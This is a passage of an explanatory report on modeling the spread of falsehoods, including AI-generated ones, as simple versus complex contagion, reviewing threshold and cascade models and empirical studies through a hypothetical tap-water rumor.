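# Modeling the spread of AI-generated falsehoods as complex contagion

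## What does it mean to model falsehoods as a contagion?

Modeling a falsehood as a contagion means treating it as something people pick up from one another, and estimating how far it will spread based on who sees whose posts and how readily each person takes up what they see. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) traces this kind of research to the 1960s, when it concerned offline social networks. Much of the mathematics comes from the study of infectious disease. With generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, false content now costs almost nothing to make, but it is not obvious which part of the contagion process this changes, if any.

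Suppose a post in a small city falsely claims that the water company has switched chemicals and that tap water is no longer safe for infants, and 4,000 people share it within a week. In one explanation, someone with a grudge or funding wrote the claim, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and planted it through a few dozen accounts. In the other, a parent misread a maintenance notice and posted a warning to a parents' group. Several members also belonged to the same school and neighborhood groups, so people there saw the warning from three or four acquaintances in one afternoon and passed it on. An investigator who knows only the total number of shares cannot tell which explanation is right. Even if someone planted the claim, other people did most of the sharing.

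Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it, and disinformation is the deliberate kind, but usage varies. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms. The report leaves intent out of its own definition because intent belongs to the person who shares a claim, not to the claim, and is very hard to establish once many people have shared the content. If a saboteur wrote the water rumor, it began as disinformation, but most of the parents who forwarded it meant well.

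A network is a set of people or accounts and the links along which content passes between them. A person's contacts are the accounts whose posts that person sees, and an exposure is one instance of seeing a claim. Adopting a claim can mean sharing it or believing it. The account where a claim starts is a seed, and the chain of shares or adoptions that follows from it is a cascade. A global cascade reaches a sizable part of the network.

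The reproduction number, written R, is the average number of further shares that one share causes. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics* (2024) uses it to approximate the early growth of a cascade: with n₀ seeds, the expected number of shares is n₀ × (1 + R + R² + …), one term for each generation of sharing. Suppose 100 accounts post the water rumor and R is 0.5. Their posts cause 50 shares, those cause 25, and the cascade stops at about 200, including the original posts. At 0.9 the total is about 1,000. At 1.1 each generation is larger than the last, with about 260 shares in the tenth alone, until the rumor begins to run out of people who have not seen it.

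Studies use the term "reproduction number" for different things. *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* counts people who start posting about a topic, whether their posts are true or false, and treats a value above 1 as a sign of an "infodemic". *Epidemiological models in health misinformation propagation of Mpox conversations* fits a disease model to tweets containing misinformation about the viral illness mpox. It reports a value of about 1.7, although the transmission and recovery rates it lists imply about 17. Comparing reproduction numbers across studies therefore requires checking what each study counts and sometimes its arithmetic.

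### Sharing and believing

Platforms record what people share but not what they come to believe, so a reproduction number estimated from platform data describes sharing, and belief may spread differently. Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that a headline's truth had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate but little effect on whether they intended to share it. In the usual design of such experiments, described in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, researchers randomly assign participants either to rate the accuracy of a set of news posts or to say whether they would share the same posts. Whether a post agrees with the participant's party predicts sharing much better than whether it is true.

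Those are stated intentions in a survey, but actual behavior on Facebook is consistent with them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had shared around 75 percent of the links without clicking on them. The headline alone may have convinced some of these people, but they could not have evaluated the article without opening it.

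A person can therefore share the water rumor on first sight "just in case" and believe it only after a neighbor repeats it, while another may believe it at once and never share it. Modelers have to specify whether they are tracking belief or sharing. In *Cognitive cascades*, Rabb, Cowen and colleagues (2021) use "contagion" only for a belief passing between two people and "cascade" for messages spreading through shares.

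### Two adoption curves

In simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance, p, of passing the claim on. The chance that n exposures all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of adopting after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The disease models and the "independent cascade" model that are common in misinformation research work this way.

Suppose a person has ten contacts and adoption means sharing. A graph plots the chance that this person has shared the water rumor against the number of contacts who have each posted it once. With p at 10 percent, the curve rises from the first contact and gradually flattens. The chance is 10 percent after one contact, 19 after two, 27 after three, 41 after five and 65 after all ten. Each extra contact adds a little less than the one before, because a new exposure matters only if all the earlier ones did not lead to sharing.

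In complex contagion, a person usually needs reinforcement from several sources before adopting. The simplest version is a strict adoption threshold, the number or fraction of a person's contacts who must adopt before that person does. If the threshold is three contacts, the probability of adoption is zero with one or two adopting contacts and 100 percent with three or more. For real people the probability would presumably rise more gradually, but the contrast with simple contagion would remain. Under simple contagion the first contact raises the probability most, whereas under complex contagion nearly all of the increase comes from the contact who meets the threshold. Social reinforcement is the added effect of hearing the same claim from another separate source.

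The threshold idea owes most to the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) imagines 100 people in a square, one of whom will riot unprompted, one after seeing one other person riot, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is one is replaced by someone whose threshold is two, the first person still breaks the window but nobody follows. In general, the proportion rioting at the next step equals the proportion whose thresholds are at or below the proportion rioting now. Because the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer people's dispositions from the size of the outcome. Likewise, the water rumor's 4,000 shares are only weak evidence that the city is gullible or that the operator is skilled.

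Granovetter listed rumors among the uses of the model, with credulity as the threshold, since some people need to hear a story from more than one person before they believe it enough to spread it. This assumes that people must believe a story before they share it, which the later experiments on sharing put in doubt. The people in Granovetter's square also respond to the crowd as a whole. In network models, each person responds only to their own contacts, so the shape of the network matters.

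The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that complex contagion differs from simple contagion because it depends on the number of separate sources rather than the number of exposures. If one contact posts the water rumor five times, the chance of sharing it rises to 41 percent under simple contagion, because each post is a new exposure. Under complex contagion with a threshold of three, the five posts count as one source and are not enough to make the person share the rumor. Of the reasons Centola and Macy gave for needing several sources, credibility is the most relevant to falsehoods, because a surprising story seems less likely to be one person's invention when different people tell it.

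They distinguished between kinds of rumor. A juicy rumor may spread on first hearing, while gossip or a bizarre urban legend may need confirmation, so evidence is needed to tell which way false claims spread online. The rule for counting sources also varies. Rabb and colleagues distinguish an absolute threshold, such as three contacts, from a proportional one, such as 30 percent of contacts. Both require three believers for a person with ten contacts, but for a person with 200, the proportional threshold rises to 60.

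Rabb and colleagues also object to both curves because neither includes what a person already believes. In their alternative, people accept a claim only if it is close enough to their present view, so a convinced opponent may hear it from every contact and still not accept it. Leaving out prior beliefs is a serious omission for claims tied to political identity, but it matters less for a rumor about tap water, on which few people hold a prior position.

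The choice of curve changes what a platform or a government should do. In *Democratized Speech and the Spread of Social Ills* (July 2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Mihaela Popa-Wyatt argues that if harmful speech spread like measles, the right response would be to cut the number of bad messages each person sees. If it spreads by reinforcement, she argues, the response should be to disrupt the conditions that make one idea, repeated by seemingly varied sources, feel like consensus. Her argument is conceptual and concerns online hate and conspiracy among people, not AI.

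The ten-contact example supports her point, but it also shows that reducing exposure can work against complex contagion if the reduction is large enough. Suppose all ten contacts have posted the rumor and a moderator removes five of the posts before this person sees them. Under simple contagion, the chance of sharing falls from 65 to 41 percent. Under a threshold of three, it does not fall, because five sources remain. If the moderator removes eight posts, the chance is 19 percent under simple contagion and zero under the threshold model. Revealing that the ten accounts belong to one operator would also reduce the chance to zero under the threshold model, without any deletions, provided the reader then counts them as one source.

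### Where generative AI enters the models

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that three common fears about generative AI were overblown: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and personalize it more closely. Each fear corresponds roughly to a variable in the models.

Volume is the number of posts or sources. More seeds raise n₀, and the total number of shares grows in proportion. At an R of 0.9, going from 100 seeds to 200 raises the total from about 1,000 shares to about 2,000, and the cascade still dies out. Under complex contagion, extra posts from one account add nothing, but extra accounts that pass for separate people help a falsehood spread. In either case, a post counts only if someone sees it. Much of Simon and colleagues' skepticism rests on this point, since attention is finite and much existing misinformation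 already goes unnoticed.

Novelty and polish affect the chance that each exposure leads to adoption. For sharing, this depends on a post's appeal, meaning how likely people are to reshare it once they see it, whether or not it is true. If each share reaches nine new people who each pass it on with a 10 percent chance, R is 0.9. Raising the chance to 12 percent makes R 1.08, which is enough for a cascade to sustain itself. When R is close to 1, a small gain in appeal can therefore matter more than a large gain in volume. Novelty may also work in the opposite direction. In *Complex Contagions*, a review of the decade after the 2007 paper, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) argue that anything costly, difficult or unfamiliar is likely to need social reinforcement. A startling new falsehood might therefore attract more attention but still face a higher threshold for belief.

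Targeting means choosing who is exposed. An operator could aim the water rumor at parents of newborns, whose p is high, or at people whose thresholds are low. In Granovetter's second crowd, recruiting one well-chosen person would turn a single broken window into a full riot. Finding that person requires knowing thresholds, which no one does in practice, and writing a more personal message does not by itself get it to the right reader.

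None of these effects requires bad intent. Simon and colleagues list a further worry, that a chatbot will produce a plausible falsehood for a user who meant no harm, though they doubt that such mistakes would spread far. Simon and Altay's later paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, adds to the list of fears people getting their information directly from AI systems and forming lasting relationships with them. In these cases, AI can alter spread in a fourth way, by participating in the network as well as being a tool for making posts.

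An AI agent is a program run by a language model that can read, post, endorse or decide without a person directing each step. People can pick up claims from agents. If three of the ten contacts in the example are agents repeating the water rumor, they may meet the person's threshold. Agents also pick up claims from others. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs among AI agents spread further on clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also each other's contacts, than on random ones. This is a sign of complex contagion, because clustering lets an agent receive the same claim from several neighbors.

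*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) adds a slower loop, in which AI systems train on what people circulate and people absorb what the systems produce. In this model, errors fade if a single amplification factor is below one and otherwise grow, even when nobody in the network is malicious. The factor is analogous to R for a cascade, but it tracks the size of errors in belief instead of the number of shares. It comes from a linear approximation that holds while beliefs are still close to the truth, so it can indicate when small errors begin to grow but is much less useful for predicting where they end up.

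## When does a claim that needs several sources spread widely?

A claim that people share only after hearing it from several contacts is hard to spread when only one person has posted it. It can start to spread if enough people need just one source and are in contact with each other. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) worked out how many are enough. In this section, adoption means sharing, since contacts can react only to posts they see.

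### Watts's cascade condition

In Watts's model, each person shares the claim once at least a fraction φ of their contacts have shared it, and never takes it back. The network is random and sparse, meaning that links form without regard to who already knows whom and everyone has few contacts compared with the size of the population. One person shares first. That person's contacts are almost never contacts of each other, so almost nobody near the start sees two sharers. Someone with k contacts, one of whom has shared, will share only if φ is at most 1/k, or equivalently if k is at most 1/φ. Watts calls people who meet this condition vulnerable; this report calls them tippable.

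Now follow the claim along a single link. Let pₖ be the share of people who have k contacts, and z the average number of contacts. The person at the far end of the link has k contacts with probability k × pₖ / z. The factor k is there because someone with eight contacts sits at the end of eight links, and so is eight times as easy to reach as someone with one. If this person is tippable, they share, and the claim travels on along their other k − 1 links. Averaging over everyone the link might lead to gives

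R = Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ / z,

where ρₖ is the share of people with k contacts who are tippable. This is a reproduction number for the first stage of the cascade. A global cascade from one seed is possible only if R exceeds 1, or equivalently if the sum of k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ exceeds the average number of contacts. Above that point the tippable people form one connected cluster that takes in a sizable part of the network. Below it they sit in small separate pockets, and the claim dies in whichever pocket it started.

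This example uses a random network in which people have four contacts on average. The number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when links form at random. Everyone has the same threshold. The last column shows R if people with up to k contacts are tippable.

| Contacts (k) | Share of people | k(k − 1) × share | Running total | Total ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.7% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
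| 3 | 19.5% | 1.17 | 1.47 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 19.5% | 2.34 | 3.81 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 15.6% | 3.13 | 6.94 | 1.73 |

At a threshold of 0.22, only people with up to four contacts are tippable, because one sharer among five contacts is only 20 percent. R is 0.95, and no global cascade can start from one seed. At 0.18, people with five contacts become tippable too, and R rises to 1.73. By Watts's formulas, the connected cluster of tippable people then covers about 65 percent of the network. Once the claim has spread through that cluster, people with six or more contacts start to see two or three sharers at once, and they share it too. The cascade ends up reaching about 98 percent of the network, which is everyone in its largest connected group. In Watts's simulations of 10,000 people at this threshold, any global cascade that occurred also reached nearly everyone it could.

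The claim can spread only once the common threshold falls to 0.20. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.21 has no effect, because the same people remain tippable. A slightly more convincing version of the water rumor might therefore make no difference or a very large one, depending on where people's thresholds already were.

People's thresholds vary, and the variation matters as much as the average. If thresholds in the same network still average 0.22 but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, R rises from 0.95 to about 1.22. People are no more credulous on average, but some with five or six contacts now have thresholds low enough for one sharer to tip them. Watts found generally that more varied thresholds make a network more prone to global cascades, the same effect as in Granovetter's square. The average number of sources people want before sharing, as reported in a survey,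 is therefore not enough to determine whether a claim can spread widely.

### Too few contacts and too many

Having too few or too many contacts can keep a claim from spreading widely. If people average fewer than about one contact, the network is fragmented and nothing travels far. If they have many, a single sharer is too small a fraction of what each person sees. At a threshold of 0.18, the condition holds when people average between just over 1 and about 5.8 contacts. At an average of ten contacts, R is only 0.10.

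Near the upper limit, cascades become rare but very large. In one of Watts's simulations, of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 contacts each, only one of 1,000 trials produced a global cascade, which reached almost the whole network. An observer of the first few hundred trials would have called the network safe. The seed that started the cascade did not visibly differ from those that failed.

A claim that starts with a random person is less likely to set off a global cascade in a network where a few people have very many contacts and most have few than in one where contacts are spread more evenly. In the uneven network, though, a well-connected person is much more likely than an average one to start a global cascade. Well-connected people are hard to persuade, but one who spreads the claim exposes many others to it, some of whom are easily persuaded.

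People on social media often follow hundreds of accounts, so if every account counts as a contact, the condition implies that almost no claim with a fractional threshold could spread globally from one post. Watts suggests counting only the incoming signals that bear on the decision. For a parent deciding whether to pass on the water rumor, those might come from five or six people with small children, not all 300 accounts in the feed.

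Watts's condition also assumes very few seeds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, note that with enough starting accounts, large cascades occur whatever the threshold, because people near those accounts immediately see several sharers. In their simulations with a threshold of one half and an average of ten contacts, cascades went abruptly from small to large once the seeded share of the network passed a critical level. An operator who can run thousands of plausible accounts may therefore start a large cascade even when Watts's condition isn't met, but only if enough real people each see several of those accounts.

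### A fraction of contacts or a number of them

How hard it is for such a claim to spread widely depends on whether the threshold for adopting it is a fraction of a person's neighbors or an absolute number of them. Centola and Macy explain that under a fractional threshold, neighbors who have not adopted a behavior discourage others from adopting it. For example, someone's willingness to refrain from littering may depend on how many neighbors refrain relative to how many litter. Under an absolute threshold, non-adopters have no influence. They suggest that an urban legend may work this way, since its credibility may depend on how many people have told it and not on how many have never mentioned it.

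Thresholds that are the same fraction of a person's contacts can require different numbers of sources. One contact in eight and six in 48 are both 12.5 percent, but the first requires one sharer and the second requires six. Centola and Macy found that contagions with these two kinds of threshold spread in qualitatively different ways.

Under an absolute threshold, adding a contact can only help a claim spread, because the contact may share it and never reduces the number of sharers. But under a fractional threshold, adding a contact who doesn't share the claim makes a person less likely to share it. Well-connected people would then hear a rumor early but pass it on late.

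An operator trying to plant the water rumor may need far more fake accounts if the threshold is fractional than if it is absolute. Suppose none of a parent's real contacts has shared the rumor, and the operator persuades the parent to follow fake accounts that all repeat it. If the threshold is three sources, three accounts are enough, however many contacts the parent has. If it is 30 percent, a parent with ten contacts must follow five fake accounts (four would make only 29 percent, since the fakes count toward the total), and a parent with 200 contacts must follow 86. Infiltration, the degree to which ordinary users follow inauthentic accounts, is therefore a much more serious problem if thresholds are absolute. An absolute threshold seems more likely for a factual rumor, because a reader hardly notices that 190 people have said nothing about tap water. A fractional threshold is more plausible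 for claims that mark group loyalty, where silence or dissent is visible and has social consequences.

If the threshold is instead an absolute number of two or more contacts, no one can be tipped by a single contact. Every ρₖ is then zero for k ≥ 2, and a single seed again fails to spread the claim on a sparse random network. To spread, such a claim needs a network where people's contacts know each other.

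### Long ties and wide bridges

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy showed that links between distant acquaintances no longer spread things further than close friendships do once people need more than one source. Sociologists had long held that these weak ties make things spread. Granovetter argued in 1973 that they carry job news further because close friends mostly know the same things already.

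Their simplest case is a ring of 1,000 people. Each person is in contact with the two nearest people on either side, so everyone has four contacts, and adjacent people have two of them in common. Each person shares the water rumor once two of their contacts have shared it. Persons 1 and 2 share it first. Person 3 is in contact with both of them and shares it next, followed by person 4, who is in contact with persons 2 and 3. The rumor spreads the same way in the other direction, so two new people share it at every step and it covers the ring in about 500 steps.

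Now suppose person 1 also has a contact on the far side of the circle, person 500. If one source were enough, person 500 would share the rumor at once and it would spread from there too, cutting the remaining time roughly in half. With a threshold of two, person 500 hears the rumor from only one person and doesn't share it.

The rumor needs three links to start on the far side. Persons 1 and 2 must both link to person 500 to give that person two sources. Person 501 already has person 500 as a neighbor but needs one more source, so the third link must run from person 1 or 2 to person 501. Once persons 500 and 501 both share the rumor, it spreads through their neighbors without further links from the near side. Centola and Macy call the number of links joining two neighborhoods the width of the bridge between them. The required width grows quickly with the threshold a, as a(a + 1)/2, from one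 link for an ordinary contagion (a = 1) to three for a = 2, six for a = 3 and ten for a = 4.

Random links almost never form such a bridge, and they can block the rumor if they replace local links. If the link between persons 5 and 6 is removed, person 6 sees only person 4 sharing and person 7 sees only person 5, so the rumor stops there. It can still spread in the other direction, but a second break on that side traps it. When each person has four contacts, local bridges are three links wide and the rumor needs all three. With ten contacts each, the bridges are 15 links wide, and some links can be removed without stopping the rumor.

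Centola and Macy then ran simulations on a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, replacing more and more of the local links with random ones. At a threshold of two, replacing a moderate share of the links sped up the spread, since some shortcuts became wide enough to use while the local structure still held. But spread failed once about 10 percent of the links were random, or about 3 percent at a threshold of three. Every run reached either at least 99 percent of the people or less than 1 percent. When a few people had more than 100 contacts and most had fewer than five, spread at a threshold of two almost always failed once 0.1 percent of the links were random.

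The parents', school and neighborhood groups shared many members, which gave the water rumor a wide bridge. A member's link to a cousin in another city is a long tie, and one message across it would not be enough to spread the rumor there. Wide bridges usually form between people who live near each other, because neighbors tend to share friends, but Guilbeault and colleagues note that platforms such as Facebook also let them form over long distances. For example, parents scattered across a country can form an online community as tightly clustered as a village.

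The position of the seeds in the network then matters. Under a strict threshold of three, thirty accounts with separate, unconnected audiences would not spread the rumor, while three accounts with the same audience could. Some field evidence supports choosing seeds this way. In their review, Guilbeault and colleagues describe an experiment by Beaman and colleagues in 200 villages in Malawi, in which researchers trained a few farmers per village in a little-known planting technique. Uptake was 56 percent more likely where a complex-contagion model had picked the farmers than where local advisers had. Because a planting technique takes labor and a season to show results, the finding applies better to claims that ask people to do something than to messages anyone can forward in a second.

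### When some people share after one source

These results depend heavily on the strict threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) loosened it slightly in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, two sharing contacts are still enough to make a person share, but someone who has seen only one also has a small chance, q, of sharing at each step.

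In one model, people on a ring keep their links to immediate neighbors, but random links across the ring replace those to their second-nearest neighbors. A rumor would stall if everyone strictly needed two sources before sharing, but when people occasionally share after only one, it first creeps around the ring one person at a time. As the unbroken run of sharers grows, so does the number of random links leading out of it, and eventually two of them reach the same distant person, who shares the rumor and starts a new run.

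How much noise this takes depends on the size of the network. For a threshold of two, q must be well above 1/√n, where n is the number of people, ignoring slowly growing factors. For a million people, 1/√n is 0.1 percent. For a threshold of three, q must be well above 1/∛n, or 1 percent for a million people, so higher thresholds need more noise. In Eckles and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 people, spread was already faster on the rewired ring than on the clustered one when q passed 0.74 percent.

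The researchers also tested real networks, including friendships in Ugandan villages, households in rural China and India, and Facebook links at American colleges. People in these simulations always shared a claim if two of their contacts had shared it, and had a 5 percent probability of sharing it if only one had. Replacing 10 percent of the links with random ones sped up the spread on average in all five sets of networks, and adding random links sped it up more than adding links between people who already had a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 25 percent more links between people with a common contact helped less than adding 10 percent more random ones. The direction of these results stayed the same when the researchers cut the 5 percent probability to 0.1 percent, and when people stopped passing the claim on after a while, as happens when a post sinks down a feed.

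Centola and Macy also tried random variation in thresholds and still found that long ties hindered spread. Eckles and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people remain adopters. In the earlier simulations, people reconsidered at every step, so someone who had adopted after one source usually dropped out before a second arrived. In the later ones, adoption mostly lasts. The two-stage process needs the run of sharers to keep growing, so it fails if people revert too easily.

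This distinction matters for falsehoods because sharing is more likely to last than belief. A repost usually stays up even if its author later doubts the claim, whereas someone who half believes a rumor after hearing it from one acquaintance may drop it when nobody else brings it up. Long ties, including those a platform creates by recommending strangers' posts, would then speed up the sharing of a claim more than settled belief in it. I expect the noisy model to describe sharing more accurately than the strict one, since people do sometimes forward things they have seen only once.

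### Echo chambers as a first bandwagon

Clustering and long ties can also affect the same cascade in different ways. *Echo chambers and viral misinformation* (Törnberg, 2018) simulated a network with one tight cluster to test whether the cluster helped a false story reach everyone else. In this model, anyone who becomes convinced of the story also shares it.

Each simulated network has 100 people with eight contacts on average, and 20 of these people make up the echo chamber. Törnberg starts with a random network and moves some of the links that lead out of the chamber to connect two members instead. The proportion moved, from zero to one, is the network polarization. At the start, a random member of the chamber and all of that member's contacts adopt the story. Everyone else adopts it once more than a given fraction of their contacts have. The cascade counts as global if it reaches more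 than half the network. Törnberg ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

At a threshold of 0.27, a network without a cluster had about a 65 percent chance of a global cascade. The chance rose to more than 85 percent at the most favorable level of polarization, around 0.6. Above 0.7 it fell quickly, presumably because too few links were left for the story to leave the cluster. The order of adoption fits a bandwagon effect. Members of the cluster adopted in the first few steps, and most outsiders followed later, with a peak around the sixth or seventh step.

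Törnberg also lowered the thresholds of the chamber's members to represent people already inclined to accept the story. Lower thresholds alone make a cascade more likely, so Törnberg compared these networks with ones where the same reductions went to people chosen at random. The cluster raised the chance of a cascade much more when the inclined people were inside it. The more inclined they were, the fewer internal links the chamber needed and the more it benefited from additional links to the outside.

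The starting group is large. A member plus eight contacts is about nine people, or 9 percent of the network. Watts's condition gives an R of about 0.02 for this threshold and number of contacts, so a single seed would have had practically no chance. Moving links into the chamber also enlarges the starting group. Each moved link gains a second end inside the chamber, so at a polarization of 0.6 the average member has nearly 12 contacts instead of eight, and about 13 people start with the story instead of nine. Some of the rise from 65 to 85 percent may therefore come from the extra seeds. Törnberg found that cascades became less likely in larger networks, as one would expect when a similar number of seeds makes up a smaller share, although the advantage of a cluster seemed if anything to grow.

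Törnberg found the same pattern when simulating spread on more realistic networks. These 7,400 networks were built from records of politicians retweeting each other in several countries, with political parties as the echo chambers. The chance of a global cascade again peaked at a polarization of about 0.55 to 0.6.

In *Rumor Propagation is Amplified by Echo Chambers in Social Media*, Choi, Chun and colleagues (2020) studied 125 rumors from six fact-checking sites, along with some 289,000 tweets and retweets about them. Rumors that echo-chamber members had spread tended to go further and faster than others. This agrees with Törnberg's model, but the study defined an echo chamber as a group of users who had spread the same rumors. A rumor that was popular for some other reason would have had more chances to pick up such users, so the association does not show that echo chambers caused the spread.

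Clustering can also keep a claim inside the group where it started. Diaz-Diaz, San Miguel and Meloni (2022), in *Echo chambers and information transmission biases in homophilic and heterophilic networks*, simulated 1,000 people split into a majority and a minority, and varied how strongly people preferred contacts from their own group. When everyone followed the same fractional threshold, a claim reached either nearly everyone or hardly anyone, and it made little difference which group it started in. They then let members of the starting group adopt a claim after a single contact, while the other group kept the threshold. If people mostly had contacts in their own group, claims from the minority almost never reached the majority, but claims from the majority did reach the minority.

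Törnberg's chamber and this one differ mainly in how outsiders are exposed to the story. In Törnberg's model, a few links from the chamber can be enough for an outsider to share the story, and the chamber spreads it best when it keeps a good number of those links. In the other model, members of a large majority have mostly majority contacts, so a few minority sharers seldom make up the fraction they need. A parents' group whose members also belong to school and neighborhood groups resembles Törnberg's chamber. A fringe forum whose members have few outside contacts is closer to the other model, and a falsehood can reach everyone there without any outsider hearing it from enough people to pass it on.

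## Do false claims need several sources to spread?

Clustering and wide bridges matter for falsehoods only if people wait for a second or third source. Observation seldom shows whether they do, because a parent with three contacts who posted the water rumor probably differs in other ways from a parent with one such contact. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling how many sources each person hears from. Two field experiments, one with hashtags and one with coupons, came close to doing so.

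### Experiments that varied the number of sources

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, used 39 Twitter bots that students had built in a graduate course. Each bot had a persona and claimed to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. It followed 100 to 200 accounts a day and unfollowed those that did not follow back within 24 hours. Once someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots.

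The bots then promoted eight hashtags that nobody had used on Twitter before. Most were harmless, such as one encouraging flu shots and one about giving a stranger a high five. Only one, a rumor that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco, resembled a falsehood. Each bot posted two tweets of its own about a hashtag and retweeted other tweets, including those of the other bots.

Mønsted and colleagues could not see which tweets a follower had read, so they assumed that a follower saw each tweet with probability q and repeated the analysis across the range of possible values. They fitted two models of retweeting. In the simple model, the chance of a retweet after N tweets is 1 − (1 − ρq)ᴺ, where ρ is the chance that a tweet leads to a retweet once seen. In the complex model, the chance depends only on the number of different bots and rises along an S-shaped curve around a threshold.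 The complex model fitted better at every value of q, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

The result is better evidence that people respond to separate sources than that they have a threshold. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many. A threshold should produce roughly the opposite error, because it holds sharing down at first. The misfit looks more like repeated tweets losing their effect, which could happen if people tire of hearing the same thing from the same account. The two models also differ in both what they count and the shape of the curve, and the researchers did not fit a model that counts sources but gives each one an independent chance of prompting a retweet. They also did not control how many bots a person followed, and someone who follows back six strangers may retweet more anyway.

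Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, addressed that last problem by random assignment. Their experiment used a mobile phone network of 48 million people and counted people as friends if they had called or texted each other over three months. A campaign encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for a mobile data product, so that other customers had either one or two encouraged friends. Adoption here means redeeming a coupon, not sharing or believing a claim.

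Some encouraged friends never redeemed the coupon, and those who did may have had friends with similar tastes, so Lee and colleagues used the random encouragement to isolate the effect of a friend's redeeming it. One friend who redeemed it raised a person's chance of redeeming a coupon within seven days by about 1 percentage point, and two raised it by about 6. Under simple contagion, two independent chances of 1 percent would have given just under 2 percent. The estimate for two friends is uncertain, but its whole 95 percent range, roughly 3.6 to 8.4 points, lies above that. The excess appeared in every time window from six hours to a week. Reinforcement was more effective when the friends shared more contacts with the person.

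This is strong causal evidence for social reinforcement, but it concerns a product, mobile data, that is more useful when one's friends are online too. That gives people a reason to wait for a second friend, and rumors have no equivalent. The analysis excluded anyone with more than two encouraged friends, so it doesn't measure the effect of a third or fourth source. A few customers also posted their coupon codes in an online community, and people redeemed four of the codes 10 to 50 times as often as the rest. The researchers dropped the affected cases, about 5 percent of the sample, which left 2.5 million observations.

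The coupon results did not fit strict thresholds, either. One friend had a small effect, and even with two friends, more than nine in ten people did not respond. The noisy model of Eckles and colleagues fits these results better.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence on actual falsehoods comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study covered about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people spread claims that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. False claims spread further and faster than true ones. The largest 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000 and took about six times as long to reach 1,500. False cascades were also deeper, with longer chains of retweets from the original post.

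The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true claims, so better-connected promoters don't explain why falsehoods spread more. Controlling for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true claim. They suggested that novelty was part of the reason. The pattern held when they removed accounts that appeared to be bots.

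The sample is biased because the researchers found cascades by looking for replies that linked to a fact-check, which left out false posts that nobody rebutted. As a check, three students judged whether the claims were true in 13,240 cascades that the fact-checkers had not covered, and the differences between true and false claims were nearly identical to those in the main sample.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that the differences in depth, breadth and shape between true and false cascades almost entirely disappear when only cascades of the same size are compared. The greater depth of false cascades had seemed to show that falsehoods travel along chains of people instead of through a few large broadcasts. The same method still found differences between videos, images, news and petitions, so it can detect distinct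 patterns of spread where they exist.

If people share false claims more readily than true ones, that alone is enough to give false claims larger and deeper cascades. Suppose each share of a true claim causes 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false one causes 70 percent more, or 0.85. Counting the original post, the true claim then gets two shares on average and the false one nearly seven. In the tenth generation, the expected number of shares is about 0.001 for the true claim and 0.2 for the false one, even though both spread by the same mechanism.

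False news therefore seems to have a higher reproduction number than true news but to spread in the same way. This is evidence against the idea that falsehoods in particular need confirmation from several people. True and false claims could still both spread at first contact or both benefit from reinforcement.

Comparing the shapes of cascades also involves guesswork, because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author and researchers have to infer whose post each person saw. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, reconstructed 28,062 of the same cascades with a different method, which favors accounts with many followers and recent retweets as the likely source. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the new and old versions had on average less than 20 percent of their links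 in common. These guesses affect a cascade's depth and shape but not its size, so the finding that falsehoods reach more people stands.

Both methods also assign each retweet only one source. If a parent retweeted the water rumor only after three contacts had posted it, the reconstruction records one of them as the source and omits the other two. The largest collection of false cascades would therefore show no reinforcement even if reinforcement had caused every retweet.

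### Why sharing records rarely settle the question

Better records would only partly help, because several other processes produce the same patterns in the data as reinforcement. The most familiar is the tendency of similar people to cluster together.

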